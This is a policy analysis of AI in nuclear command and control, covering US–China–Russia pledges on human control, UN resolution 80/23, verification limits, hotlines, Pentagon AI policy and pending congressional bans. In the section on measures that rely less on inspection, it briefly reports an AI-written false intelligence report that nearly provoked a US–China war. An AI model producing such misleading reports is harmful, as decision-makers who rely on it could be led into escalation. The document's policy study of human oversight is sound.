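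In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise. The same month, the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva, though Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that these probably did not cover nuclear decisions. On 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point.

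The Lima statement is the best evidence that the United States can change what another nuclear power is willing to say. In *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, Robert Daly, a China specialist at the Wilson Center in Washington, called it the first kind of nuclear agreement between the two countries. That is a slight exaggeration, because Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1998 not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Nobody can check whether either side is keeping to the 1998 agreement or the Lima statement, and either side could reverse its commitments in minutes.

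China also gave up very little by agreeing, since its leader is unlikely to want a computer to order a launch for him. Two months earlier, it had declined the Seoul text, which covered how a nuclear decision is informed. The sentence it later accepted covered only the decision itself. China may have disliked something else about the Seoul text, but the two choices would make sense if its government is willing to promise that a person decides and doesn't want to promise anything about the software that advises him.

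The United States made its promise in 2022, and China did not match it for two years. China made its own promise after American officials had asked for a statement, at Biden's last meeting with Xi before leaving office. Leading by example probably helped, because Biden could hardly have asked for a promise that his own government had refused to make, but it took diplomacy as well.

Russia received the same appeal in May 2024 but made no joint statement with the United States. It kept its Perimeter system and continued developing the Poseidon torpedo. There is no publicly visible sign that American restraint has influenced Russian nuclear command.

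### The vote on resolution 80/23

The General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command for the first time when it adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

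The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the reasons that six of them gave:

| Countries | Vote | Reason |
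|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text left out the possible benefits of AI for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI risks beyond NC3, and differences in how countries run their systems and disclose information about them |

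The American objection has some merit. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as better verification. Its demand for human control also covers whole command and communications systems, whereas the American rule covers only actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. General Neuman wants software to route messages, and a strict reader of the resolution might say that no human controls the routing.

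Still, the United States could have abstained, as China did, and explained its reservations. Instead it voted with Russia and North Korea against a text whose central idea it had asked other countries to accept a year earlier. RSIS interprets the opposition from four of the five NPT-recognised nuclear powers as a sign that they wanted to avoid even a non-binding standard for their conduct. This would explain why Britain and France, which had already made the promise, did not want the Assembly to demand it.

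A related vote shows more clearly that American policy had changed. In 2024 the United States supported the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general. In November 2025 it voted against a similar text in committee, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". They gave this reason for opposing the general resolution, not the nuclear one, but it would apply to almost any UN text on AI.

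Neither resolution is binding, and their main practical effect is to keep the subject on the UN's agenda. The Assembly scheduled AI in nuclear command for the session that opened in September 2026, and the general resolution provided for a three-day meeting of governments during 2026. The Indian think tank ORF, in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), considers resolution 80/23 a cautious step towards lower risk but expects rivalry and uneven commitments to limit its effect.

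The United States drew back from the REAIM summits too. The third summit, which SIPRI notes the organisers had postponed, took place in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. Britain and France, which had once followed an American lead, endorsed it even though the United States had not.

### The loss of older agreements

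The New START treaty expired the same month. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries that the treaty's limits were too low now that China was building up its own forces. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so the expiry ended little actual verification. But it also removed a reason for American and Russian officials to keep talking to each other about how their nuclear forces work.

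The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The promise of human control that the United States made in its report to the conference therefore remains a national statement. An agreed document could have included a shared version, however weak, for diplomats to quote at the next conference in about five years.

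Perry World House thinks nuclear powers that cannot agree on the number of their missiles may still be able to agree on AI in nuclear command. Governments worry about AI in a way that they no longer seem to worry about warhead numbers, and there has already been modest progress on the subject outside the old treaties. AI in nuclear command might offer more room for agreement than AI or nuclear weapons would separately.

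### The United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that the White House meant a set of practical deals by the phrase, while the Chinese government meant a doctrine. On AI, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke about a different problem from nuclear command. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

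The next US-China talks on AI, planned for September, would be the first under Trump, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a regular dialogue and a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. The White House promised a meeting of the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

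The published accounts of that visit again differ in emphasis. As quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), the American account announces the dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese account affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's word for AI. Trump and Xi agreed to use the word, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but the Chinese account still refers to AI.

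In 2024 American officials were asking China to endorse human control, but in September 2026 China seemed to be the one trying to persuade the other. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

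Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Such an exchange could be useful for nuclear command, since both armed forces need test methods. But Bessent and He are economic officials, and testing a chatbot before release is very different from testing a program that filters missile tracks. To get any further on nuclear command, the dialogue would need people who know how the two countries' warning centres work.

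### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans would "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He said both sides also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

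VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The closest Chinese statement is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said but does not confirm it, because Xi's words could apply equally to AI in chatbots or power stations. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

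More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders could clarify it at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where officials expected them to meet for the fourth time that year.

Set beside the earlier promises, Bessent's version is both broader and vaguer:

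| Promise | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, first made with the United States in 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, advice and the sending of orders |
| Chinese account, September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | Whether it applies to weapons at all |
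| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | What counts as involvement, and whether China would describe the agreement the same way |

Unlike the Lima statement, the Shenzhen understanding would cover conventional weapons. That could help keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, which the American human-in-the-loop rule does little to prevent. But Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", which would include an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute. He also used two different thresholds, "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Under the second, an automated attack on a single satellite might not require human involvement, although it could be the most dangerous act of the war if the satellite carried nuclear orders.

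The understanding is too new and too thinly documented to show that China has followed an American lead. At most, the Trump administration has now endorsed an understanding on military AI in general that is similar to the one Biden obtained on nuclear weapons. China had already publicly supported human control, so it may not have had to change its position.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published nearly identical versions, so the declaration has a firmer basis than the understanding on AI. News reports on the declaration mention UN reform, fuel supplies and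 international courts, but not AI.

The declaration sets no date for the dialogue. Putin said it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war 41 years earlier. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

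Even so, the declaration could matter for AI. Russia opposed resolution 80/23 because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject first, and the three largest now have a promised dialogue where they could do that. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said officials would continue to coordinate at working level. If Russia refused to put AI on the agenda, its objection at the UN would look like an excuse.

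### Why China distrusts American proposals

Chinese officials object to American nuclear diplomacy for reasons that have little to do with AI. China has consistently refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The Pentagon expects China to have around 1,000 warheads by 2030, still far fewer than the United States. In China's view, the countries with the most weapons should cut their arsenals before asking others for anything.

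China's smaller arsenal also makes openness riskier. China relies partly on the United States not knowing where Chinese missiles are or how orders reach them. An American official who asks how much AI the Chinese command system uses may want to prevent an accident, but the answer would also help anyone planning to disable that system. The United States runs the same risk when it discloses such information, but far more of its weapons would survive an attack.

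China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 its officials urged the other nuclear powers to adopt the same policy. The United States has not adopted it. From Beijing's perspective, Americans want a promise about the software behind a nuclear decision while keeping the option to use nuclear weapons first. Many American officials give China's promise little weight because nobody can verify it. But nobody can verify the American promise to keep a human in the loop either, so Chinese planners have the same reason to discount it.

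Recent American policy has added to these suspicions. In 2025 Trump announced the Golden Dome, a large expansion of missile defence, and in August 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, spoke of "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear weapons, which he meant as a way to manage escalation. A Chinese planner could conclude that the United States was preparing to use a few nuclear weapons and shoot down any missiles fired in retaliation. In May 2026, according to Gulf Today (2026), Xi and Putin jointly condemned American nuclear policy as irresponsible and declared their "resolute opposition to hegemonism and unilateralism".

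China's 2021 position paper on military AI asks major powers not to seek absolute military superiority through AI, and warns that pursuing advantage could lead to "strategic miscalculation" and damage "strategic mutual trust". American behaviour gives Chinese officials grounds for this complaint. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Bessent said in the interview announcing the Shenzhen understanding that the restrictions would continue and that American companies had to keep their lead. He saw no contradiction between competing and agreeing on human control. A Chinese official could suspect that the United States wanted to slow Chinese military AI by any means available, including an agreement.

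Some of these reasons are self-serving. China is expanding its arsenal quickly and has never published a detailed account of it, which makes other countries more suspicious of its intentions. It has also used talks as a bargaining chip. In July 2024, it suspended arms control discussions because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But American officials can take China's reasons into account without accepting them. Proposals that require China to disclose how its command system works will probably fail, while proposals about what each side does to the other have a better chance. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was fairly hopeful about the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI.

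### Why software limits are hard to verify

New START allowed inspectors to visit missile bases up to 18 times a year. They could count the warheads on a particular missile and compare the count with the other government's declaration. Between visits, the two governments monitored each other's silos by satellite. To cheat, a country would have had to build and hide large objects.

Inspectors checking a limit on software have nothing comparable to count. Suppose a treaty banned AI from recommending nuclear strikes, and one of the 1,000 computers in a country's command network held a forbidden program. Inspectors who examined 50 computers at random would have a 5 per cent chance of including that one. They would also have to recognise the program, which is hard because a modern AI model is mostly a long list of numbers.

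Inspectors could use a mathematical fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one character of a program is altered. The two governments could agree on an approved version of some warning software, record its fingerprint, and check later that the copy in the warning centre still matched. This would detect tampering with that copy but not a different program on another machine, and an operator could install a new version an hour after the inspectors left.

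The promise is even harder to verify because it concerns people as much as computers. An officer who weighs a recommendation for two minutes may use the same software and press the same button as one who approves it without thinking, so inspecting the code could not tell them apart. Inspectors would learn more by watching exercises and reading training manuals, but armed forces guard these almost as closely as the code.

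The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to catch cheating can also make a country that keeps its word less safe by exposing its weaknesses. Kimball's proposed audits of warning software would run into this problem. A War on the Rocks article argues that AI has so many civilian and military uses, and is changing so fast, that governments are reluctant to accept limits whose drawbacks they cannot predict.

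Depp and Scharre's proposed ban on large uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons would be easier to monitor than a limit on AI decision support. Such a vehicle would need a base, crews to load it and flight tests, which foreign intelligence services might notice. Satellites might still have trouble telling whether a drone's weapons were nuclear.

Perry World House thinks people exaggerate some of the obstacles. AI models change within months, but armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so an agreement would not go out of date as quickly as the models do. Because the technology comes from private companies, some of the methods for testing it are already public, and governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing secret programs. A shared test standard would give both sides the same idea of what a careful government should do, though it would not prove that either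 had used it.

### Measures that rely less on inspection

If verification is not possible, governments can still use confidence-building measures, which are non-binding steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. War on the Rocks places the September dialogue and the incident channel in this category, since neither limits anyone's AI or includes any checks. Such measures do not depend on friendly relations. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several while building up enormous arsenals.

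Shared definitions would be a modest place to start. The United States and China could each answer the same questions about invented cases, such as whether a human is still in control if a program discards a missile track that no operator sees, or if the operator sees only an hourly summary. The answers would reveal nothing about real systems, but they would show whether "human control" means roughly the same thing to both governments. They would also settle whether "SI" includes an ordinary program that sorts radar data, which few people outside the Trump administration would call superintelligent.

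Another proposal is *a ban on AI-initiated attacks on NC3*. Each government would promise that none of its AI systems could begin an attack, including a cyberattack, on another country's nuclear command without a human decision. The promise covers what a government does to its rivals, so the government would not have to disclose anything about its own warning system. It would also have an interest in keeping the promise, because a rival that lost contact with its nuclear forces might assume a first strike was coming.

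Other countries could only partly verify compliance. If Chinese engineers found an intruder in their command network, they might eventually trace it to the United States, but they probably could not tell whether a person or a program had started the attack. The rule would work better if each government accepted responsibility for everything its software did. It also has a large gap, since it would let people attack NC3 deliberately. A ban on all such attacks would be safer, but American planners who want to stop missiles before launch would be much less willing to accept it, and intelligence agencies would not want to give up spying on the same networks.

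*Hotlines* have the longest record. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. A 1987 agreement added permanent centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election, which shows that a hotline can work without changing what the other side does.

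The new US-China channel is meant for AI incidents. As a possible example, War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. If this account is even partly right, a quick call could have been valuable.

In a simpler case, an American AI program meant to test the defences of American networks gets into a Chinese satellite control system by mistake. Chinese officers see an attack on equipment that carries nuclear orders. An American official calls to say that it is an accident. A government that was really attacking would say the same, so the words alone should not reassure anyone. But the caller can also say which computers the program is using and when it will stop, and the Chinese can check both. The call gives them a reason not to act until they have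 finished checking.

A crisis channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have often treated such calls as a reward for good relations, while American officials see them as a precaution for when relations are bad. Xi's comments in Shenzhen were more encouraging. He called for open communication channels and mechanisms to manage crises, and warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Regular tests of the channel in quiet periods would show whether Chinese officials had accepted the idea of keeping it open.

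The equipment has to survive a crisis too. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has promoted CATALINK, a simple and very robust messaging network that several nuclear powers could share. Its designers want to use open-source technology so that each government can inspect the parts itself rather than trust a rival's engineers.

*Notifications* would give warning officers information before they need it. The United States and Russia have a 1988 agreement to notify each other of long-range missile launches, and Russia and China have had one since 2009. The United States and China have none, though China told the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It carried out another Pacific test in July 2026. A regular arrangement would be especially useful if both countries adopted AI for early warning, because software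 trained on past data may misclassify an unusual launch, and an officer who already knew about the test could correct the error.

Confidence-building measures can fail. Russia stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document in 2023. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, where diplomats keep meeting but nothing changes for the people who operate the weapons. Still, when a government suddenly stops sending notifications or answering calls, its rivals learn that something has changed, perhaps early enough to prepare.

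Joint study of how an AI error could start a war would require even less trust. Kitsch Liao, a China analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He said commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officers could work through such scenarios together, using invented countries and software. Each side would see when the other's officers stopped trusting the information on their screens and picked up the phone.

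## Whether US institutions can deliver

American officers would need to know what their own rules allow before working through a hypothetical warning crisis with Chinese counterparts, and it is unclear whether anyone has written those rules in enough detail. A president who chose caution would need officials to write instructions, engineers to test software against them, diplomats to explain them abroad, and a Congress willing to fund the work. Some of the institutions involved have lost staff since 2025, while the Pentagon has been pushing its offices to adopt AI faster.

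### What guidance the Pentagon has

Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists and a former White House arms control official, said that "as far as we can tell" the Pentagon had no standing guidance on using AI in NC3. Al-Sibai quotes the remark from a Politico article in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*. Wolfsthal cannot see classified guidance, and his organisation wants stricter rules. Participants in the organisation's own 2025 workshop also knew of no agreed guidance, but this adds little independent confirmation.

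A senior official replied that "the administration supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons". The official repeated the policy without explaining how to apply it. An engineer designing a warning display still doesn't know how much of the underlying data an operator has to see. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who runs wargames with AI, told Politico that senior commanders had asked for a tool that could absorb the results of a wargame and tell them the solution in a real crisis. With detailed guidance, STRATCOM would know whether it may have such a tool.

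A new Nuclear Posture Review or the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) could have supplied the detail. The Trump administration does not appear to have published a review by early December 2026, so the 2022 review is still the latest. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 version of the directive as current in July and noted that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has never had a clear definition. The directive covers weapons, so it probably would not apply to a program that filters satellite warnings. Since the 2024 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, but it does not have to tell the public.

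### Who could say no

Even good guidance would need someone to enforce it across a system with many owners. In 2018 the Pentagon made the commander of STRATCOM responsible for NC3 as a whole and assigned its own acquisition chief to coordinate what the armed services buy for the system. But the services still pay for most of the equipment and run the programmes.

If the Space Force bought software that discards false missile tracks, Space Command's crews would use it, and STRATCOM would be responsible for the integrity of the resulting warnings. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) might advise on how to test it, and the Pentagon's policy office would presumably decide whether discarding a track is an action "critical to informing" the president. Each office could do its job properly and assume that another had asked whether operators should see the discarded tracks.

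STRATCOM's commander could refuse to rely on the software, but only if his staff knew what it did and noticed when the supplier changed it. Both are harder for programs outside NC3 whose output NC3 uses.

Congress may rearrange these responsibilities again. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also be the Pentagon's chief information officer. Giving one official authority over networks could make it easier to trace where AI enters nuclear command. But if the military services kept their current authority, the new post would add another office to consult.

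### The "AI-first" programme

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave these offices a strong reason to hurry. Its AI programme consists of three memoranda dated 9 January and a speech three days later by Pete Hegseth, the secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy is a six-page memo in which Hegseth orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026).

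Hegseth tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system does what its users intend. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. CDAO must rank AI projects by speed and impact and report on them monthly.

*On testing*, he lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the department's research chief, can waive any requirement not set by statute. These changes do not abolish testing, and some test procedures are needlessly slow. But CDAO is one of the offices that would have to tell a commander that a program was not ready, and its superiors now measure it by how quickly programs enter service.

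A 30-day deadline would be very hard to meet for software near a nuclear decision. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 a day for a month. A computer could run that many simulated alarms overnight, but testers could not run that many with real crews in a month to see whether people noticed the software's mistakes. They would also have to start again when the next model arrived.

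The memo contains no exemption for nuclear systems and no instruction to put AI into NC3. However, Hegseth addressed it to the heads of all the combatant commands, including STRATCOM. STRATCOM's commander therefore had 30 days to appoint an official to lead AI integration and to choose at least three projects to speed up. One of the memo's seven leading projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The description doesn't specify whether that includes nuclear deterrence, and the memo has a classified annex.

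This is weak evidence that the Pentagon is rushing AI into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp, writing five months after the memo, thought nuclear uses were a lower priority. The human-in-the-loop rule is a policy and not a statute, but a board of officials is unlikely to claim that it can waive a president's public commitment. The more realistic worry is that the board could waive a test for an intelligence program whose output later reaches a warning centre. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but outsiders would probably not hear about it.

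Other instructions in the memo could help or harm nuclear safety, depending on how officials use them. Offices that refuse CDAO's requests for data must now justify the refusal within seven days, which could give evaluators the realistic data they often lack. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review, but warning crews need such exercises to keep their skills at working without it.

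### Fewer testers and fewer diplomats

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the armed services to judge their own purchases, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

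The office then faced a second cut. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In the same year, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted for a bill that would add to the office's work by requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI perform as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

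Hegseth justified the first cut by saying that much of the office's work duplicated other testing and was not required by law. His argument has some merit, since the services carry out most tests themselves and the office mainly plans and reviews them. If the office closed, STRATCOM and the Air Force would still test nuclear systems, but the Pentagon would lose the judgement of people who neither bought the software nor need it to succeed. The 46 remaining staff cover major programmes across the whole Pentagon, and few of them can be specialists in both machine learning and nuclear command.

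The State Department has shrunk too. In July 2025 it dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 diplomats based in the United States, and merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in the same reorganisation. Those figures cover the whole department, so they do not show how many arms control specialists left. But the old arms control bureau did much of the work on AI and nuclear weapons. It commissioned the CNA study of AI in nuclear operations, and Paul Dean was an official there when he made his 2024 appeal to Russia and China.

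The loss matters more now that the Treasury must prepare for AI talks with China. People who understand missile warning still work elsewhere in government. Pranay Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, is now at Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Lending a few laboratory specialists to the delegation would be quicker than rebuilding the bureau.

### Why nuclear officials put other problems first

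Vaddi offers a less political explanation for slow progress. He told Schneider that when he and Chris McGuire raised AI during the Biden administration, people who worked on nuclear weapons generally answered that they had many other problems. They were trying to decide how many more weapons the country needed, and modernisation programmes were running late and over budget. China wanted more territory, Russia wanted to coerce a NATO member, and both put pressure on decades-old promises to protect allies.

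Most nuclear specialists also did not see what AI would change. Vaddi says they were unsure how the armed forces would use it and whether to think of it as an advantage for the attacker or the defender. An official who has to explain to Congress next week why a missile is behind schedule can easily put off these questions.

McGuire says people now think about the risk every day, so ignorance is no longer the problem. But the competing work has also grown. The Senate committee's bill would fully fund the Pentagon's nuclear modernisation and allow up to two additional nuclear weapon programmes. These efforts come with contracts, deadlines and members of Congress who ask about delays. Guidance on AI has none of these unless a president or Congress imposes them. FAS's proposal to write safety findings into the requirements for new equipment would help, because the safety work would then belong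 to programmes that already have a budget and a schedule.

### What Congress has done

In 2026, Congress has come closer than ever to passing a law that bans AI from making nuclear launch decisions. The idea had bipartisan support from the start. Republican Ken Buck and Democrats Edward Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer sponsored a 2023 bill against autonomous nuclear launch, but it did not become law.

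| Measure | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill on autonomous launch | No federal money for autonomous nuclear targeting or launch without meaningful human control | Not enacted |
| 2025 defence act | Statement of policy on AI and nuclear safeguards | Law |
| 2026 defence act | Steering committee on advanced AI; permanent minimum of 400 land-based missiles | Law |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Left out of the Senate committee's text |
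| Senate committee's 2027 defence bill | Ban on AI decisions to launch or detonate; reviews, test criteria and incident records for military AI | In negotiation in mid-November |
| House 2027 defence bill | AI incident reporting; faster deployment of AI models | Passed the House in July |

The committee's ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would rule out an American dead hand, but unlike the 2023 bill, it does not cover the selection of targets, so it would not affect a program that ranked strike options for the president. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt it.

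Some of the committee's other clauses could matter more for everyday safety. Military AI systems would have to let a person intervene or shut them down, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Nuclear commands could learn a lot from a near miss in conventional air defence if someone with the right clearance passed the report on. The committee also wants a senior official to oversee a study of whether AI is eroding essential military skills.

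The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and calls for AI agents across the department "at scale and speed". The House bill is similarly mixed. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes an incident-reporting programme alongside a framework for approving and deploying AI models more quickly.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) shows how much more specific the law could be. The bill would make a named commander accountable for each use of an AI-enabled weapon and stop an uncrewed weapon from choosing new targets after it lost contact with its operators. The second rule would address part of Depp and Scharre's worry about nuclear-armed drones. However, the committee based its text mainly on a different Democratic bill, from Jack Reed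 and Chris Coons.

Republicans, who controlled the committee, accepted the Reed-Coons language before debate began, so the nuclear ban seems to face little partisan opposition. Whether it becomes law depends on other disputes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the whole bill in July because of its cost and Trump's military action against Iran. Committee staff began negotiating a compromise in September anyway.

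Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, predicted that the leaders of the two armed services committees would meet the following week and that a vote before December was unlikely. It said an act would probably pass eventually, although the senior Democrat on the House committee doubted that Trump would sign one. Reports on the House bill's AI clauses do not mention a matching nuclear ban, so the negotiators may have to decide whether to keep the Senate's. If the bill fails, supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, which could at least produce hearings on the missing guidance.

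The 2026 act already gives Congress one way to ask questions. It requires a steering committee of senior Pentagon leaders to study the military consequences of very advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The committee must report by 31 January 2027. But LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before then. Its busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority.

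Congress has been much firmer about missiles than about software. The 2026 act moved the minimum of 400 land-based missiles into permanent law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The Senate's 2027 bill would forbid any reduction in those missiles' responsiveness or alert level, which would block some of the slower launch postures that Kimball and Gryazin want. A president could still decide to wait out a reported attack, because the clause covers only the missiles' condition, but he could not make waiting the only option by storing their warheads separately.

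### Secrecy and the AI companies

Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge, as Wolfsthal acknowledged when he wrote "as far as we can tell". The Pentagon may have a detailed classified rule for AI in NC3. Such a rule could work well inside the government, but it would not reassure China, and companies without the right clearances could not design their software to comply with it.

Members of the armed services committees can ask for classified briefings, but they need to know what to ask for. A program the Pentagon bought for intelligence analysis may not appear in any briefing on nuclear command. According to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, its bill includes a report every four years on plans for nuclear weapons and their command system. Lawmakers could require the report to list the AI that supplies data to the command system, in a classified annex if necessary.

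Private companies know some things about military AI that Congress does not. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, describes plans to put commercial language models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Nobody has shown that these models are part of nuclear command, but analysts could use them to write reports that nuclear planners read.

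Commercial models are also poorly suited to nuclear certification, in which engineers examine one version of a system and then keep it unchanged. Companies replace their models every few months. If the Pentagon updates the model, the old test results may no longer apply. If it keeps the old one, it depends on the company to keep supporting a product that its other customers have abandoned.

Smaller firms work closer to nuclear missions. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", and that it has tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were correct. That accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since a daily forecast that North Korea would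 not launch a missile would usually be right. The company also says that it helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation. If true, this is the kind of benefit that supporters of adoption promise, but outsiders have only the company's account of it.

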